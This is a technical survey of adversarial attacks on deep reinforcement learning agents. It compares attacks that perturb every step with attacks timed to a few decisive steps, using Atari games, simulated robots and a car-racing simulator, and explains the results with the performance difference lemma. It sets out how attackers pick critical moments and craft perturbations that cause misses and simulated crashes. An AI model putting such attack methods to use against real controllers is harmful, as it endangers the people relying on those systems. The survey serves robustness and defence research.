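# Concentration of deep reinforcement learning policy fragility at a small set of decisive states

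## What does it mean to perturb a few steps of an episode?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network, by trial and error, to choose a long series of actions that earns as much total reward as possible. A very small change to the network's input can make it choose a bad action, and the damage depends on when the change comes. In the Atari game Pong, for example, the agent moves a paddle on the right of the screen, a computer opponent moves one on the left, and each tries to stop the ball getting past. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) compare two moments at which an attacker slightly alters the agent's view of the screen. At step 25 the ball is far from the agent's paddle, and the alteration doesn't affect the score. At step 84 the ball is about to arrive, and the alteration makes the agent move down instead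 of up, so it misses the ball and loses the point. Lin, Hong and colleagues picked these two moments to illustrate an idea, so the example doesn't show how common each kind of moment is.

### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning treats a game like this as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action, the game moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a reward. In Pong the state includes where the ball and paddles are and how they are moving. The Farama Foundation's *Pong* documentation lists six actions and says that the agent gains a point when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses one when the ball passes the agent's own paddle. An episode is one run from start to finish, here a whole game, and the return is the total reward collected in it. In Pong the return lies between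 −21 and +21. Many papers discount later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, with γ between 0 and 1.

A policy is the rule that turns what the agent sees into an action. V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows its policy. Q(s,a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s, whether or not the policy would have picked a, and then follows the policy.

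When the ball is far away, Q is almost the same for "up" and "down" because the agent has enough steps left to undo a wrong move. When the ball is arriving, Q is about a point lower for the wrong direction. This gap, V(s) − Q(s,a), is the action loss.

The agents in these experiments were mostly trained with a handful of methods. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN. The network takes the last four screens as input, because a single image does not show the full situation, and each screen is shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. It estimates Q for every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. This Q assumes the best possible play afterwards, so it differs slightly from the Q defined above. The agent chooses an action only on every fourth frame, where a frame is one image,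 and repeats that action in between. In Space Invaders the researchers used every third frame, because a gap of four made the blinking lasers invisible. The Atari runs at 60 frames a second, so a DQN agent usually makes about fifteen decisions a second, and each decision is one step.

Other agents draw their actions from learned probabilities. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) presented A3C, whose network outputs a probability for each action and, separately, an estimate of V. PPO, presented in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), also learns probabilities. For simulated robots, whose actions are continuous quantities rather than button presses, the PPO network outputs the centre of a bell curve from which the agent draws its action.

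Perturbing a DQN agent's observation helps an attacker only if it changes the agent's top action, because otherwise the agent behaves exactly as before. With A3C or PPO, a perturbation can also have an effect by making some actions more or less likely. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that an altered observation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes what the policy decides at that step.

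### Changing what the agent sees

An observation perturbation changes what the agent sees but not the true state of the environment. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard formal definition. When the true state is s, the attacker shows the agent a different state from an allowed set B(s). The agent acts on the state it was shown, but the environment moves on from s. In the paper's example, a car with a slightly wrong GPS reading plans its route from the wrong position and may hit a wall.

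The allowed set is usually a small box around the true observation. Its size, ε, is the largest change allowed to any single input value. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ε of 1/255, or about 0.004, is one grey level in an 8-bit image.

Tiny changes to the pixels can be enough to change the agent's action because their effects add up. An attacker who has the network can compute its gradient, which is how much the output would move if each pixel changed slightly. The attacker then changes every pixel, within the limit, in whichever direction counts against the action the agent prefers. Each change has almost no effect alone, but a stack of four 84 by 84 images has 28,224 input values, and the changes all move the output in the same direction. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

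Attackers differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the network's structure and parameters, and so can compute its gradients. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes a worst case in which the attacker also knows every defence in place and follows the true state in real time. A black-box attacker doesn't have access to the network, but can train a substitute on the same task and craft perturbations against it. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) restricts the attacker further, to starting with recordings of safe behaviour and not querying the victim beyond its normal operation. White-box results are best read as a measure of how bad the effects of an attack can be, and they provide little evidence of how likely an attack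 is.

The small box also restricts the attacker, which may favour the agent. Sun and colleagues show a driving scene in which a conventional perturbation of 15/255 adds visible noise but leaves the pedestrians on the crossing in place. Their own attack uses an image generator to remove the pedestrians. In various environments, the attack cut returns by more than half, even with defences that had worked well against conventional attacks. Most of the evidence on few-step attacks comes from small perturbations, so an agent that withstands those may still fail against larger, more meaningful changes.

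### Attacking at every step

This line of work starts with *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* by Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017). They trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with DQN, A3C and TRPO, an older relative of PPO. For each pairing of game and method, they trained five policies from different random initializations and kept up to three that scored within 80% of the maximum, so that the attacked agents were competent players. They perturbed the agent's input at every step and averaged the undiscounted return over ten episodes.

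In many cases, an ε of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Concentrating the same total change in a few pixels, instead of spreading it thinly, did the most harm. In one Pong example, this added a fake ball below the real one.

An ε of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level, so rounding removes the perturbation if the altered image is stored in the usual 8-bit form. An attacker therefore has to change the pixel values after the image has been converted from 8-bit form and before the network reads them. The result is strong evidence about the network but weaker evidence about what an attacker could do in front of a camera.

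Huang and colleagues also tested attackers without access to the victim. Perturbations made for one policy still worked on another policy trained by the same method, though less well, and they were weaker still on a policy trained by a different method. Even across training methods, the perturbations significantly lowered the return in most games, particularly at larger ε.

An attack that perturbs every step of an episode doesn't reveal which steps did the damage. In a game like Pong, it corrupts the agent's view both when the ball is at the far end of the screen and when it is at the paddle, and the experimenter sees only the final score. Lin and colleagues named this the uniform attack and objected that constant interference is easier to detect and that much of it is pointless, since reward comes rarely in many tasks. They also noted that any wrong label counts as a success when attacking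 an image classifier, whereas an attack on an agent succeeds only to the extent that it reduces reward.

### Attacking at a few steps

Lin and colleagues turned this into an optimisation problem. Take an episode of L steps. At each step t the attacker makes two choices: a switch b_t, which is 1 to attack and 0 to leave the step alone, and a perturbation δ_t to use if the switch is on. The agent then sees s_t + b_t·δ_t in place of s_t. The attacker's budget, Γ, is the number of steps it may touch, and Γ is much smaller than L. The problem is to

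minimise the expected return over b_1, …, b_L and δ_1, …, δ_L,

subject to b_t ∈ {0, 1} for every t, and b_1 + … + b_L ≤ Γ.

Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, use nearly the same problem for simulated driving and state the size limit explicitly, allowing no entry of δ_t to exceed ε. Their attacker maximises its own reward, with the aim of causing collisions.

Two details affect how to interpret the results of these experiments. First, δ_t applies to the agent's whole input at step t, which in Atari means all four stacked frames. The next step's input is clean again unless the attacker perturbs it too, which counts as another perturbed step. If an attacker instead altered a single frame and left it in the stack, that one change would affect several decisions. Second, the attack rate is the number of perturbed steps divided by the number of steps in the episode, so the same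 number of perturbations gives a higher rate when a successful attack ends the episode early, for instance by crashing the car.

The budget means little unless mistakes do more harm at some steps than at others, and an older result suggests that they do. When Mnih and colleagues scored DQN, they made the agent take a random action with a probability of 5% at each step. Some of those actions will have been the right ones anyway, so slightly fewer than 5% of steps were mistakes. The agent still averaged 20 points in Pong, one short of the maximum. An attacker allowed to perturb 5% of the steps can cause about as many mistakes, but it can choose when they happen and often which wrong action the agent takes.

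Finding the exact best steps to attack is hard because there are so many possible timings. Each step is either attacked or not, so an episode of L steps has 2^L timings, which is more than 10^30 for 100 steps. Even with a tight limit on the number of attacks, many timings remain. In an episode of 1,000 steps, there are 1,000 ways to attack once, about 8 trillion ways to attack five times, and around 10^85 ways to attack fifty times. The attacker must also choose the perturbations for each timing. It cannot plan them from a recording of a normal episode, because the episode no longer matches the recording after the first changed action.

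The count of timings slightly overstates the difficulty, though. Zhang and colleagues proved that for a fixed policy the worst possible every-step attacker satisfies a Bellman equation, so the worst outcome from one state follows from the worst outcomes of the states that come next. The same reasoning extends to an attacker with a limited number of perturbations. Write W_k(s) for the lowest expected return from state s with k perturbations left. Then W_0 is the ordinary V, and W_k(s) is the smaller of the expected return from leaving this step alone, with k perturbations still left, and the expected return from making the worst perturbation now, with k − 1 left. This avoids listing 2^L timings, but it needs a value for every state the game can reach, which is feasible in a toy problem but not when the states are stacks of images. In practice attackers use a rule of thumb to pick moments,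 as Lin and colleagues did when they matched the every-step attack with about a quarter of the steps, or they train a second network to pick them, as Fan and colleagues do.

Every published figure for a few-step attack is an upper bound on the minimum number of perturbations needed. If an attacker ruins an episode with five perturbations, a better search might find a way to do it with two.

A single successful attack can show how few perturbed steps suffice to cause a failure, but not whether the remaining steps are safe. Fan and colleagues write that critical attack opportunities are inherently sparse, and give the example of an intersection, where the best time to attack is often while the car is crossing. That may well be right, but it does not follow from the fact that a few perturbations cause a crash. In Pong, the attack at step 84 might have worked just as well at step 83, or on the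 ball's next approach. To show that the other steps are safe, someone has to attack them too, or prove that no allowed perturbation there could do serious harm.

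## How few perturbed steps have been enough to ruin an episode?

Published answers range from a single step to a quarter of the episode. Tasks and agents differ, but much of the range comes from what the experimenters counted. One paper counts two steps for each point the agent loses, while another counts 120 over a whole game. A low count also doesn't show whether the timing mattered. The experiments that settle this fix the number of perturbations and vary only their timing.

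### The same number of perturbations at different moments

Kos and Song (2017) made an early comparison of this kind in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*. They trained an A3C agent to play Pong from images shrunk to 42 by 42 pixels. They used the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by a fixed amount ε, here 0.001, in the direction the gradient gives.

In one condition, Kos and Song perturbed every tenth frame, or about 125 frames per episode. In another, they perturbed a frame only when the agent's own estimate of V was above 1.4, reasoning that the agent is then close to a reward and that this is the time to disrupt it. This affected about 120 frames per episode. The value-timed attack did far more harm than the evenly spaced one, which did little. They show the damage only as curves, without an exact figure for the difference.

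They also tried computing a new perturbation at every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame and saved nine-tenths of the computation. It is still an every-step attack, because every frame the agent sees is perturbed.

Yu, Chen and Lin (2023), in *Learning key steps to attack deep reinforcement learning agents*, used random timing as the control. Their victims were DQN agents from a public software library, and their attacker was a second DQN network that decides at each step whether to perturb. The attacker's reward at step t is

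−r_t − λ·b_t,

where r_t is the victim's reward and b_t is 1 if the attacker perturbs that step and 0 otherwise. The penalty λ makes the attacker thrifty. Yu and colleagues prove that, as long as the budget actually constrains the attacker, setting a penalty is equivalent to setting a budget: every λ has a matching budget with the same best attack.

They trained the attacker for 200 million frames, as long as the victims had trained. They then compared it with three other timing rules that attacked the same share of steps: random selection, Kos and Song's value threshold, and the rule of Lin and colleagues, which attacks when the agent strongly prefers its top-ranked action to its lowest-ranked one. All four used the fast gradient sign method with an ε of 0.01, about two and a half grey levels. The returns below are averages over ten episodes.

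| Game | Steps perturbed | No attack | Random timing | Value rule | Preference rule | Learned timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3.9% | 18.4 | 15.4 | 15.7 | −11.4 | −21.0 |
| Space Invaders | 10.3% | 1,063 | 1,292 | 1,018 | 398 | 103.5 |
| Seaquest | 13.5% | 1,280 | 978 | 662 | 746 | 362 |
| Riverraid | 17.9% | 12,912 | 8,981 | 7,014 | 3,495 | 446 |

In Pong, the agent lost all ten games 21–0 when the timing of the perturbations was learned, but it lost three points a game when the same share of perturbations was timed at random. This is the clearest evidence that the damage depends mostly on timing, at least in Pong. The Space Invaders scores are much noisier, with standard deviations of 750 to 800 points for the unattacked and randomly attacked agents, so the apparent gain from random perturbations there means little.

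The value rule did no better than chance in Pong, which seems to conflict with Kos and Song's result. Yu and colleagues attacked a different kind of agent, used a larger perturbation, and perturbed a smaller share of steps, and any of these differences might explain the discrepancy. The rule is less dependable than the first experiment suggested. Yu and colleagues also constructed a three-step example in which an attacker with two perturbations can leave the agent with a reward of −10, while both older rules leave it with −1. A high count of perturbed steps can therefore result from a poor timing rule as well as from a robust agent.

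With only 10 million frames of training, an attacker that learned when to perturb still brought the Pong agent's score down to −20.5 by perturbing 5.3% of steps. But in Riverraid, simple timing rules were competitive with learned timing when attackers could perturb fewer than about 20% of steps.

The advantage of good timing also depends on access to the agent's network. In a black-box version of the attack, Yu and colleagues computed the perturbations on a substitute agent with the same architecture but a different random start. In Pong, learned timing still cut the return to −17.2 by perturbing 3.1% of steps. In Space Invaders, Seaquest and Riverraid, no timing method beat random timing. The Riverraid agent kept 9,891 of its 11,057 points with 42.8% of its steps perturbed. Yu and colleagues suspect that many of the perturbations failed to fool the agent. This seems likely and would explain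 why timing made no difference.

One of their black-box Pong results suggests how few perturbations it can take to make an agent lose a point. With λ set to 1, the attacker's penalty for each perturbation equaled the value of a point. The attacker perturbed about 0.1% of steps, and the agent's return fell by nearly four points, from 18.4 to 14.7. An unattacked game lasted about 2,500 steps, so 0.1% is two or three perturbations per game, or between one and four allowing for rounding.

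These counts may make the attack look slightly more efficient than it was. Yu and colleagues let the attacker alter only the newest of the four stacked frames, but they don't make clear whether the altered frame stays in the stack for the next three decisions and could affect those too.

### Matching an attack on every step

Lin and colleagues asked how far the attack rate can fall before a timed attack becomes weaker than the every-step attack. They tested DQN and A3C agents in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. Their rule computes the agent's preference in state s as

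c(s) = max_a π(s,a) − min_a π(s,a),

where π(s,a) is the probability of action a, and attacks whenever c(s) is at least some threshold β. For DQN agents, they first converted the Q estimates into probabilities.

Lin and colleagues made each perturbation with a method by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for a small change to the image that makes the agent take a chosen action. They chose the action the agent ranked lowest and limited ε to 0.007, just under two grey levels. Raising β lowers the attack rate. For each game and agent, they looked for the lowest rate at which the return was as low as when every step was attacked. This rate averaged 25%. In every game except Pong, the DQN agent tended to be the more vulnerable of the two.

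An agent can lose most of its return well before an attack does as much damage as perturbing every step. In Yu and colleagues' Pong test, perturbing 3.9% of steps under the same preference rule cut the DQN agent's score from 18.4 to −11.4, about three-quarters of the way to the minimum of −21.

A more recent study, *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the claim that timed attacks match the every-step attack. It proposes an attack that takes earlier perturbations into account when making the next one. For comparison, the study also tested an every-step fast gradient sign attack and three timed methods against DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO agents in six Atari games. The timed methods were Lin and colleagues' rule, a method the paper credits to Kos and Song, and EDGE, a tool for explaining an agent's behaviour that can also identify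 its critical steps.

He and colleagues write that the timed methods did less damage than the every-step attack because critical states are hard to locate. Their Breakout results only partly fit this claim. The unattacked agents scored 356–427. The every-step attack reduced their scores to 34–41, EDGE to 43–50, and Lin and colleagues' rule to 44–58. The method credited to Kos and Song reduced them to 31–39, lower than the every-step attack for three of the four agents. Those three gaps are only two or three points, with standard deviations of around four, so the fairest reading is a tie.

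Perturbing fewer steps can do as much damage as perturbing every step because the fast gradient sign method is far from an ideal attack. It pushes the agent away from its preferred action without checking which action replaces it, and some of the replacements may be harmless or even helpful. An ideal attacker allowed to perturb every step would do at least as much damage as a few-step attack, since it could copy that attack and leave the other steps alone.

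The other five games provide stronger evidence against timed attacks. The every-step attack was stronger in 59 of 60 comparisons (three timed methods, four agents and five games). In Pong, it reduced all four agents' scores to about −20, while Lin and colleagues' rule left the A3C agent at −10.8. In Chopper Command, the agents kept 11% to 13% of their normal scores under the every-step attack and 28% to 33% under Lin and colleagues' rule.

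He and colleagues don't report how many steps the timed methods perturbed. A rule with a strict threshold perturbs few steps and does less damage for that reason alone, so the results don't refute the 25% figure. They do show that a timed attack can't be assumed to do as much damage as an every-step attack. A few steps could still do most of the damage, since in Chopper Command even the weakest timed attack removed about two-thirds of the score.

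When He and colleagues attacked the Breakout agents through a substitute network, the order reversed. The every-step attack left the agents with 118 to 130 points, and the timed methods left them with 57 to 95. Timing can't easily explain this, because a perturbation that doesn't transfer to the victim should fail at critical moments too. At least one timed method, EDGE, used Carlini and Wagner's method instead of the fast gradient sign method, so the comparison mixes timing with the type of perturbation. The black-box averages for Qbert and Space Invaders in the paper's appendix also match the white-box ones in almost every entry, which looks like a copying error. The black-box figures deserve little weight until someone checks them.

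### Six steps or fewer

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, limited both how many steps the attacker could perturb and how many pixels it could change. Their most striking result comes from Breakout. In this game, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and loses one of five lives when the ball gets past. They attacked DQN, PPO2 (a version of PPO), and two other methods that learn action probabilities, A2C and ACKTR. The attacker could not see inside the network, but it could submit images and see the resulting action probabilities.

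To pick its moments, the attacker measured how undecided the agent was, using the entropy of its m action probabilities p_i:

ζ = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_m log p_m) / log m.

ζ is 0 when the agent is certain and 1 when all actions are equally likely. The attacker perturbed a step only when ζ was below a threshold, assuming that confident decisions are the ones worth disrupting. It then tried up to 400 images, each with a single pixel changed, and stopped as soon as one changed the agent's action.

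Qu and colleagues cut the DQN agent's reward from 224 to 13.7 by attacking an average of six frames, about 1.1% of the 535 frames they report for an average episode. Each frame is one step, since the agent makes a decision at every frame. With the same settings, attacking 27 frames was enough to significantly reduce the PPO2 agent's reward.

Those two counts depend on both the agent and the threshold. Qu and colleagues suggest that a given threshold selects far fewer steps for a DQN agent because its probabilities are converted from Q estimates. The PPO2 agent might have failed after fewer than 27 perturbed steps.

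The attack is also less minimal than "one pixel" suggests, because the attacker may turn that pixel from black to white, which is 255 times the one-grey-level change in other experiments. Testing 400 trial images for each decision would require up to 6,000 queries a second at normal game speed, although Qu and colleagues found that starting from the previous successful pixel made the search much shorter and sometimes unnecessary.

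Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report the lowest counts. (This is a different group from the one that used an image generator to remove pedestrians.) They designed two attacks. The critical point attack looks ahead with a learned model of the game. At each step the attacker predicts where the game will be M steps later if left alone, and where it will be if the agent is tricked into each possible sequence of N actions. It compares the two predictions with a hand-written measure of danger, T, and attacks when

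|T(s′) − T(s)| > Δ,

where s is the predicted state without an attack, s′ the predicted state with one, and Δ a threshold. In Pong and Breakout, T combines the distance between paddle and ball with the chance that the ball is about to get past.

Sun and colleagues attacked A3C agents in those two games, increasing N until they stopped the paddle from reaching the ball, which took two steps. In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, one step was enough. The driving agent was trained with DDPG, a method for continuous actions, and steered using sensor readings such as its speed and its distance from the centre of the road. At each step, the attacker tried 200 steering angles and predicted how far off-centre each would leave the car three steps later. Sun and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes with different thresholds, and the most effective one-step attacks usually ended in a collision or loss of control.

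Their second method, the antagonist attack, needs no hand-written measure. A second network learns when to attack and which wrong action to cause, with a budget of one to five steps per episode. It needed three steps in Pong and Breakout. Sun and colleagues also tested it on PPO agents controlling four simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The number of steps needed to reduce the reward significantly was:

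- one for Hopper, a one-legged robot
- two for InvertedPendulum, a cart balancing a pole
- three for Walker2d, a two-legged walker
- five for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner

A MuJoCo step takes about 4 milliseconds, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the attacker can break the agent within 20 milliseconds. This is the total time the agent sees altered input, and the attack may take longer because the attacked steps needn't be consecutive.

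Sun and colleagues report no comparison with randomly timed attacks for these counts, so it is unclear whether Hopper fails after one perturbation at the right moment or at almost any moment. They also do not state a limit on the perturbation size, ε. They used Carlini and Wagner's method because it can produce the chosen action every time. Their counts are therefore best read as the number of wrong actions needed, and an attacker who can change each pixel by only one or two grey levels might need more attempts.

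They compared their attacks with Lin and colleagues' preference rule, which needed six steps in Pong and five in Breakout to do as much damage as the two-step attack. In TORCS, against an A3C driver with seven steering positions, the rule needed about 80 steps out of 400 to match a single well-chosen one. It tended to attack on a straight stretch of road, where the driver had strong preferences but a mistake mattered little. The 80-step figure is therefore a poor measure of the driver's robustness, because it mostly reflects how badly the rule suits driving.

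There is no general agreement on when to attack. Li, Pan and Cambria (2022) point out in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* that some published rules time the attack for when the agent strongly prefers one action, and others for when its Q estimates vary little between actions. These are almost opposite conditions.

### What the percentages are percentages of

Sun and colleagues counted perturbed steps over only part of each Atari game. They report the preference rule's six steps in Pong as an attack rate of 9.0%, which implies about 67 steps in total, and its five in Breakout as 4.5%, which implies about 111. A full game of Pong is far longer. Kos and Song perturbed every tenth frame and made 125 perturbations, which implies about 1,250 frames, and Yu and colleagues' unattacked games averaged 2,499 steps.

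Sun and colleagues describe their three-step Atari result as three steps "in one life cycle". In Breakout that presumably means one life. Pong has no lives, so there it most likely means the play for a single point. That reading is consistent with Kos and Song's figure for the length of a game, since 21 points of 67 steps each come to about 1,400 steps, which is close to theirs.

Counted per game, the Pong results differ by about a factor of three, although the reported figures of two steps and 120 steps differ by a factor of sixty. If each two-step attack makes the agent lose one point, the attacker needs 42 perturbations to make it lose 21–0. Yu and colleagues' 3.9% of steps comes to about 97 perturbations if attacked games last as long as normal ones, and fewer if they are shorter. Kos and Song used about 120. The preference rule, at six steps a point, would need 126.

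In Breakout the ranking reverses. Two steps per life adds up to ten over a five-life game, more than the six that Qu and colleagues needed against a different agent. Those six work out to about one per life. The attacked DQN agent scored 13.7 points, or less than three per life, compared with about 45 per life normally. These averages suggest that nearly every perturbation made the agent lose a life, although Qu and colleagues don't report how many did. If so, one perturbation would have been enough in a game with a single life.

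Successful attacks also end episodes early, which raises the percentage of frames attacked. Qu and colleagues' plots show the total number of frames falling in all six of their games as the number of attacked frames rises, most clearly in Breakout. Qu and colleagues don't say whether their average of 535 frames comes from attacked or unattacked episodes. If unattacked episodes last 535 frames and the attack halves them, six perturbed frames are 2.2% of the frames the agent played. If 535 is the length of the shortened episodes, six perturbed frames are less than 1.1% of a normal game.

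The TORCS attack rate also depends on the episode length used to calculate it. One perturbed step in a full 400-step drive is 0.25%. In Sun and colleagues' worked example, the attacker strikes at step 64 and expects serious damage by step 67. If the drive ended there, the same single perturbation would give a rate of 1.5%. Li and colleagues' measure has this effect because it divides the attacks so far by the steps so far. Dividing by the length of an unattacked episode or reporting the number of attacks would avoid the problem.

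The studies also differ in how much damage they aim for. Lin and colleagues aimed to match the damage done by attacking every step. Sun and colleagues looked for the smallest number of steps that reduced the reward significantly, and Qu and colleagues reported whatever results their threshold produced. None of them measured how many perturbations it takes to cause a fixed loss, such as halving the return, which would allow a direct comparison. Yu and colleagues come closest, because they plot return against attack rate for several timing rules, including random timing.

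Recent work on robots and world models uses "sparse" more loosely. *ANNIE* (2025) presents attacks on robots that follow instructions. Its basic sparse attack perturbs frames at fixed intervals, which is every third frame in ANNIE-3. An adaptive version chooses frames according to the situation and skips more as the robot nears the end of an action. *ARB4WM* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that learn a model of their environment and use it to choose actions. One of its attacks perturbs every n-th frame to find the lowest frequency that destabilises the agent.

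Attacking an agent at fixed intervals shows how often it can tolerate interference, but not how few well-timed perturbations would ruin an episode. Periodic tests probably overestimate that number, since evenly spaced perturbations were the weaker condition in Kos and Song's experiment. The overestimate may be smaller for world-model agents, which carry an internal memory from step to step, because a single perturbation can distort the memory that later decisions rely on.

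The table below gives each count with its own denominator. "Implied" marks a length worked out from the published counts and rates.

| Study | Agent and task | Steps perturbed | Out of | Damage | Attacker's access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kos and Song | A3C, Pong | About 120 | One game, about 1,250 (implied) | Far more than 125 evenly spaced perturbations | White-box |
| Lin and colleagues | DQN and A3C, five Atari games | 25% on average | One episode | Equal to the every-step attack | White-box |
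| Qu and colleagues | DQN, Breakout | 6 | One game, 535 on average | Reward falls from 224 to 13.7 | Queries only |
| Qu and colleagues | PPO2, Breakout | 27 | One game, length not stated | Significant decline | Queries only |
| Sun and colleagues | A3C, Pong | 2 | One point, about 67 (implied) | Paddle misses the ball | White-box, plus a model of the game |
| Sun and colleagues | A3C, Breakout | 2 | One life, about 111 (implied) | Paddle misses the ball | White-box, plus a model of the game |
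| Sun and colleagues | DDPG, TORCS | 1 | One full drive, about 400 | Usually a collision or loss of control | White-box, plus a model of the car's movement |
| Sun and colleagues | PPO, four MuJoCo tasks | 1 to 5 | One episode, length not stated | Significant fall in reward | White-box, plus training against the agent |
| Yu and colleagues | DQN, Pong | 3.9% | One game, about 2,500 unattacked | Return falls from 18.4 to −21.0 (random timing: 15.4) | White-box, plus training against the agent |
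| Yu and colleagues | DQN, three other Atari games | 10.3% to 17.9% | One episode, about 1,200 to 1,800 unattacked | Agent loses 72% to 97% of its score | White-box, plus training against the agent |
| He and colleagues | DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO, six Atari games | Not reported | Not reported | Mostly less than the every-step attack | White-box |

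## How can a handful of wrong actions account for the whole loss?

By perturbing six steps, Qu and colleagues reduced a Breakout agent's score by about 210 points. At the other 500 or so steps, the agent saw the unaltered screen and chose its own actions. A formula from reinforcement learning theory can divide the lost points among the steps, and it assigns all of them to the six perturbed ones.

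### Adding up the losses

An attacked agent is equivalent to an ordinary agent with a different policy. As Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) explain in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, if the attacker shows the agent h(s) in place of the true state s, the agent behaves exactly as if it saw s and followed the policy π(a|h(s)). Measuring the damage from an attack therefore means comparing the two policies in the same game.

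Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a formula for the difference in return between any two policies, now usually called the performance difference lemma. They wanted to measure how much a new policy improved on an old one, but the formula also applies to a policy that an attacker has made worse. Suppose an attacked episode passes through the true states s_0, s_1, …, s_T, with actions a_t and rewards r_t. V and Q are the value functions of the unattacked policy, and V(s_T) is zero because the episode ends there. The derivation has three steps.

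1. Write the value of the starting state as a chain of differences:
V(s_0) = [V(s_0) − γV(s_1)] + [γV(s_1) − γ²V(s_2)] + … + [γ^(T−1)·V(s_{T−1}) − γ^T·V(s_T)].
Everything after the first term cancels or is zero.

2. Subtract the discounted rewards that the attacked agent collected. Step t then contributes
γ^t · [V(s_t) − r_t − γV(s_{t+1})].

3. Average over many attacked episodes. For a given state and action, r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) averages out to Q(s_t,a_t), by the definition of Q. So

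expected return lost = expected sum over t of γ^t · [V(s_t) − Q(s_t,a_t)].

The term in brackets is the action loss, so the return lost to an attack is the discounted sum of the action losses along the path the attacked agent takes.

Kakade and Langford proved this for tasks that never end, with values scaled by 1 − γ. Wen Sun's *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (2021) derives it with unscaled values, and *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) proves a version for episodes of fixed length. There, the state must include the number of steps left, because the same position is worth less when little time remains.

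Steps that the attacker leaves alone add nothing to the sum. A DQN agent takes its usual action there, so Q(s,a) equals V(s) and the action loss is exactly zero. An A3C or PPO agent may happen to draw a better or worse action than usual, but V is the average of Q over the policy's own choices, so these differences average out to zero. The perturbed steps account for the entire loss. (For an agent with an internal memory, the state has to include that memory, so corrupting it can cause a loss even if the action stays the same.)

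With γ set to 1, dividing the points lost in a published result by the number of perturbed steps gives the average action loss, provided that each perturbation affected only one decision. For six perturbed steps and 210 lost points, the average is 35, so at least one wrong action must have lost 35 points or more. The agent normally scored about 45 points per life.

More generally, if k wrong actions lose a return of L, at least one of them has an action loss of L/k or more. So if no action loss in the task exceeds μ, an attacker must perturb at least L/μ steps to take away L. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call μ the recoverability parameter. They use it to study imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's demonstrations. In that setting, μ is the largest action loss the expert could suffer, so it is small when the expert can recover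 from any single bad action.

If an attack can ruin the agent's performance by changing only a few actions, the agent must be able to reach at least one decisive state, meaning a state in which some available wrong action loses a large share of the return it could still earn.

### When a step is worth attacking

If the attacker perturbs only step t, every other term in the sum is zero and the damage is γ^t times the action loss at that step. This is worth doing only if the state is flippable, meaning that a perturbation of the allowed size can change the policy's action. At least one of the wrong actions the attacker can cause must also have a large action loss.

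The return lost at a step also depends on which wrong action the agent takes. Qiaoben and colleagues attacked a PPO agent controlling Hopper, a one-legged robot, with an ε of 0.07. An attack that only pushed the agent's choices as far as possible from its normal ones cut the return from 3,290 to 1,869. Their own attack first trained a separate policy to minimize the return, then perturbed the observations so that the agent would imitate that policy. This cut the return to 112. Both attacks perturbed every step with the same ε, so most of the gap presumably comes from which wrong actions the agent took.

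When an attacker can perturb more than one step, not every attacked step needs to have a large action loss. A wrong action with no action loss of its own may still be useful if it leads to a state where the next wrong action does serious harm. The two-step attack on Pong by Sun and colleagues may work this way. If the paddle could still have reached the ball after the first wrong move, the first action loss was close to zero and the second was about a whole point. The sum of action losses shows when the agent's prospects fell, which may be after the attack began.

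An attacker can do more damage by leaving some of the agent's actions unchanged. Qiaoben and colleagues built a small grid with one exit worth +1 and another worth −1, in which the best and worst routes both go right at the same square. To make the agent end at −1, an attacker must let it make its normal move at that square.

### What the task contributes and what the policy contributes

An action loss depends on how well the agent plays after the mistake. A wrong turn might cost a good driver a few seconds and a poor one the whole race. To separate the two influences, write V* and Q* for the values under the best possible play. Adding and subtracting them gives an exact split:

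V − Q = [V* − Q*] + {[Q* − Q] − [V* − V]}.

The task part, V* − Q*, is what a perfect player would lose if forced to take the wrong action once, and it can't be negative. The rest, in curly brackets, is the recovery shortfall. Q* − Q is how far the policy falls short of perfect play after the wrong action, and V* − V is how far it already fell short before that action.

*Of Moments and Matching* (2021) describes two small tasks that differ in whether the agent can recover from a mistake. In Cliff, a single mistake traps the agent for the rest of the episode. In Loop, a mistake takes the agent out of the good state, but one correct move brings it back. A learner that has never seen the other state may not know that move and can keep making mistakes until the episode ends.

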